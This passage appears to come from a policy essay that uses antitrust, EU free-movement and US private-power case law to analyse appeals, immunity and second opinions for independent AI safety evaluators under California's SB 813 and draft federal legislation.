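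*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) was about a corrupted interpretation of a safety code. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran too low, and its version had a short time delay. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on this part of the code. In 1971 he and colleagues arranged with the subcommittee's chairman for the company to send the society a carefully worded question. The chairman drafted an answer that cast doubt on the safety of time delays, and the society sent it on its own letterhead. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the letter to Hydrolevel's potential customers.

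The Supreme Court held the society liable because its officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. That gives standards bodies a strong reason to watch their volunteers. But Hydrolevel had to prove a scheme by a competitor, and the ruling came 11 years after the letter.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a plastics manufacturer wanted the National Electrical Code to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal at the association's 1980 meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The largest of these conduit makers argued that it was only trying to influence governments, many of which adopt the code as law, and courts usually protect lobbying from antitrust claims. The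 Supreme Court rejected this defence because companies with a financial interest had themselves exercised the power to decide a private standard. However, the plastics manufacturer claimed damages only for sales it lost through the code's influence in the market, not for sales it lost because governments had adopted the code.

Competitors interfered in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, and Radiant Burners alleged that they did so in its case too. But an independent AI evaluator that honestly misjudges a system has probably broken no antitrust law. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a claim from an oil well equipment maker after an industry body had long delayed approving its product. Buyers could still purchase the unapproved product, and the court saw no sign that competitors had shut the company out.

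These cases could also be used against AI evaluators that act together. If the members of a group such as the AI Evaluator Forum all refuse any developer that rejects their minimum conditions, a developer might call it a boycott. The evaluators would have a good defense if the conditions only protect the quality of their work, but they should avoid agreeing on prices.

### Private certifiers with public power

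European law can apply to a private certifier without proof of a conspiracy. DVGW, a private German association, certified a copper water-pipe fitting made by the Italian company Fra.bo and later cancelled the certificate. It had rejected a test report from an Italian laboratory it did not recognise, and had added a 3,000-hour test to its standard. German rules presumed that DVGW-certified fittings complied with the law. A manufacturer could in theory prove compliance another way, but hardly anyone in Germany bought uncertified fittings.

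In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on free movement of goods apply to a private certifier if national law treats the products it certifies as compliant and this restricts the sale of products without its certificate. The ruling lets a company challenge the requirement itself, such as an unreasonable test, whereas in most appeals it can only argue that the evaluator applied the requirement incorrectly.

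The court left it to German judges to decide whether DVGW had good reasons for its test. *Fra.bo* also concerns barriers to trade between member states, so it might not help a German company that a German certifier refused for purely local reasons. Under the AI Act, a developer can choose among notified bodies in many countries, which makes it harder to argue that one of them controls the market. The ruling would be more useful if one country gave special legal effect to a private AI certificate and the certifier then ignored tests done elsewhere.

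American courts have treated the power of private organisations as a constitutional question. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers, and federal law requires most of them to belong to it. It ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, to stop certain practices, and in 2023 it accused the firm of violating that order thousands of times. FINRA sought to expel Alpine through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it and would have put Alpine out of business.

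In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from carrying out such an expulsion until the SEC reviewed it or the deadline to request review passed. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not make such a decision without government supervision. The ruling was preliminary and concerned one fast-track procedure, and the court did not find Alpine innocent or FINRA's other powers unlawful.

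A private evaluator licensed under the FRONTIER Act would report on a developer's precautions but could not take a model off the market, so *Alpine* might not apply. If Congress gave an evaluator's refusal immediate legal effect, *Alpine* would matter, and officials would need to review the refusal before it took effect, with a short deadline in case the model was dangerous. The argument concerns federal power and would not directly restrict a state scheme such as California's.

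### What California's law leaves out

The final text of SB 813 gives no appeal to an applicant that the state refuses to designate or to a developer that fails an IVO's audit. A refused applicant could still ask a court to review the agency's decision, but judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions. A failed developer could hire another IVO, and the text on GovBuddy doesn't require it to disclose the failure. Developers can therefore recover easily from a wrongful refusal, but they can just as easily shop for a lenient evaluator.

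The Government Operations Agency could correct much of this without new legislation. It must consider existing standards when writing its criteria for IVOs, so it could borrow ISO/IEC 17065's rules on giving reasons and handling appeals. It must also publish and regularly review its criteria, which already gives developers and evaluators more warning than the federal framework does.

The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know which tests work and have reason to object when a rival promotes a standard that favours its own products. But the largest developers might all agree on a test that only they can afford to pass. *Allied Tube* would offer a small developer little protection, because the agency makes the final decision and the law generally protects companies that lobby a government. The law already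 requires a report to the legislature on the groups' findings, but the agency should also publish the groups' proposals and name the employers of the people who made them.

An IVO that conspired with a developer against the developer's rival would struggle to claim immunity from federal antitrust law. Private companies can get that immunity when they carry out a clear state policy under active state supervision, but SB 813 does not provide for officials to review individual audits.

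### Whether evaluators should be immune from lawsuits

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, so an evaluator would not owe damages for carelessness alone.

There is a good argument for giving evaluators legal immunity. A frontier developer has far more money than most evaluators, and could sue a small non-profit over an unfavourable report. Legal bills might ruin the evaluator even if it won, so the mere threat of a lawsuit could lead it to soften its conclusions. Evaluators that fear large damages might also refuse good systems or leave the field.

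Immunity also has a serious drawback: people harmed by a careless approval would lose a claim like the one that French courts allowed the PIP patients to bring. In the illustrative model, immunity lowers A. If A falls from 9 to 2 while R stays at 1, the evaluator's threshold rises from 10% to 33%, so an evaluator that was too strict becomes too lenient. Commercial pressure from clients would make it even more lenient.

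The draft text published by the US House of Representatives (2026) would let the federal centre suspend or revoke an IVO's licence and publish summaries of audit findings. Supporters could argue that the government would use these powers to discipline careless evaluators in place of lawsuits. But the section that grants the powers would expire after three years. If Congress let it lapse while the immunity continued, careless evaluators would face neither lawsuits nor federal supervision.

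A narrower immunity would be better. Congress could bar developers from suing over honest findings, since an appeal is a better way to correct mistakes. Careless evaluators would remain liable to the people they injure, up to a limit that insurance can cover. Evaluators that secretly work with a client's competitor should get no protection. The draft's exception for willful misconduct might already cover such cases, since it would probably apply to the *Hydrolevel* scheme.

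### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What a wrongly refused developer gains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | It can prepare, and can identify a decision that breaks the rules | Developers may tune their systems to the tests |
| Deadlines | It gets an answer before its money runs out | A rushed evaluator may refuse to be safe |
| Written reasons | It knows what to fix or dispute | Detailed reasons may reveal how to hide a fault |
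| "Insufficient evidence" verdict | It avoids being labelled unsafe | Evaluators may use it to avoid hard decisions |
| Independent re-evaluation | It can get the decision reversed | It costs money and may encourage shopping |
| Damages | It recovers some of its losses | Lawsuits take years and may frighten evaluators into approving |

Published criteria and written reasons are easy to provide, and the other remedies depend on them. An appeal panel cannot judge whether a refusal was wrong without knowing what the system had to do and why it failed. Kalkar and colleagues usefully add that, for each serious deficiency, the evaluator should describe both the problem and the evidence that would show the developer had fixed it. A better reason than "The chatbot gives unsafe medical advice" would give the number of unsafe answers, the kind of question that produced them and the result that the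 chatbot must reach on a retest. The evaluator can hold back the exact questions so that the developer doesn't simply train the chatbot on them.

An evaluator that is unsure whether to pass or fail a system can return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", but it should have to say why the evidence is missing. The developer can hand over any records it withheld, and the evaluator can run more tests if it ran too few. Sometimes, however, nobody has invented a test that would answer the question, and the developer can do nothing about that. Lawmakers have to decide in advance whether such a system may be sold, because an evaluator has no special authority to choose how much unmeasured risk the public should accept.

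Damages seem less suitable for honest mistakes. A start-up might lose a million dollars in sales because of an evaluation that cost $17,750, the OSHA fee from the earlier example. An evaluator that had to pay 56 times its fee in damages would either charge much more or approve doubtful systems. It could afford to refund the fee and pay for the re-evaluation, and would still have a reason to be careful. Full damages make more sense for bad faith, as in the antitrust cases.

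### A second opinion without shopping for a pass

Re-evaluation is the most direct way to correct mistakes, but its results depend heavily on its rules. The table compares four rules, again using invented numbers. It assumes that each evaluator wrongly approves 10% of defective systems and wrongly refuses 20% of sound ones, that evaluators make their mistakes independently, and that every refused developer keeps trying for as long as the rule allows.

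| Rule | Defective systems approved | Sound systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| The first decision is final | 10% | 20% |
| One pass from a second evaluator is enough | 19% | 4% |
| One pass from any of five evaluators is enough | 41% | 0.03% |
| If a second evaluator disagrees with a refusal, a third decides | 10.9% | 7.2% |

Letting developers try five evaluators almost eliminates wrongful refusals but quadruples the number of defective systems approved. The last rule, which requires a developer to get two passes to overturn one refusal, removes nearly two-thirds of wrongful refusals and barely increases the number of defective systems approved.

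The benefit would be smaller in practice because evaluators often share methods and so make the same mistakes. The reviewer should therefore use a different method where one exists.

The developer must not choose the reviewers, or it will pick lenient ones. A regulator or a fund could assign them, much as Kalkar and colleagues propose for their second panel. The reviewers should test the version of the system that failed. If the developer changes the system, the new version should go back for a new evaluation, by an evaluator who knows about the earlier refusal.

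Reviewers who know that a colleague has already refused a system may be reluctant to disagree, so they could run their own tests before reading the first evaluator's report and then explain any difference in the results. Both reports should stay on record whatever the outcome. The AI Act has a small safeguard against developers shopping for a favorable evaluator. A developer that applies to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another. This prevents simultaneous applications, but it does not stop a developer from applying to another body after a refusal.

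If a review is cheap, more developers will ask for one, whether their case is good or hopeless. One solution is to require a deposit, smaller for small companies, that the developer gets back if it wins. During the review, the system should normally stay off the market if a mistake could kill people. A less dangerous system could go on sale with a notice that its evaluation is in dispute.

Developers have no reason to appeal against a wrongful approval. If reviewers examined only refusals, evaluators would learn to avoid criticism by approving doubtful systems. The body that assigns reviewers should therefore also send them a random sample of approved systems.
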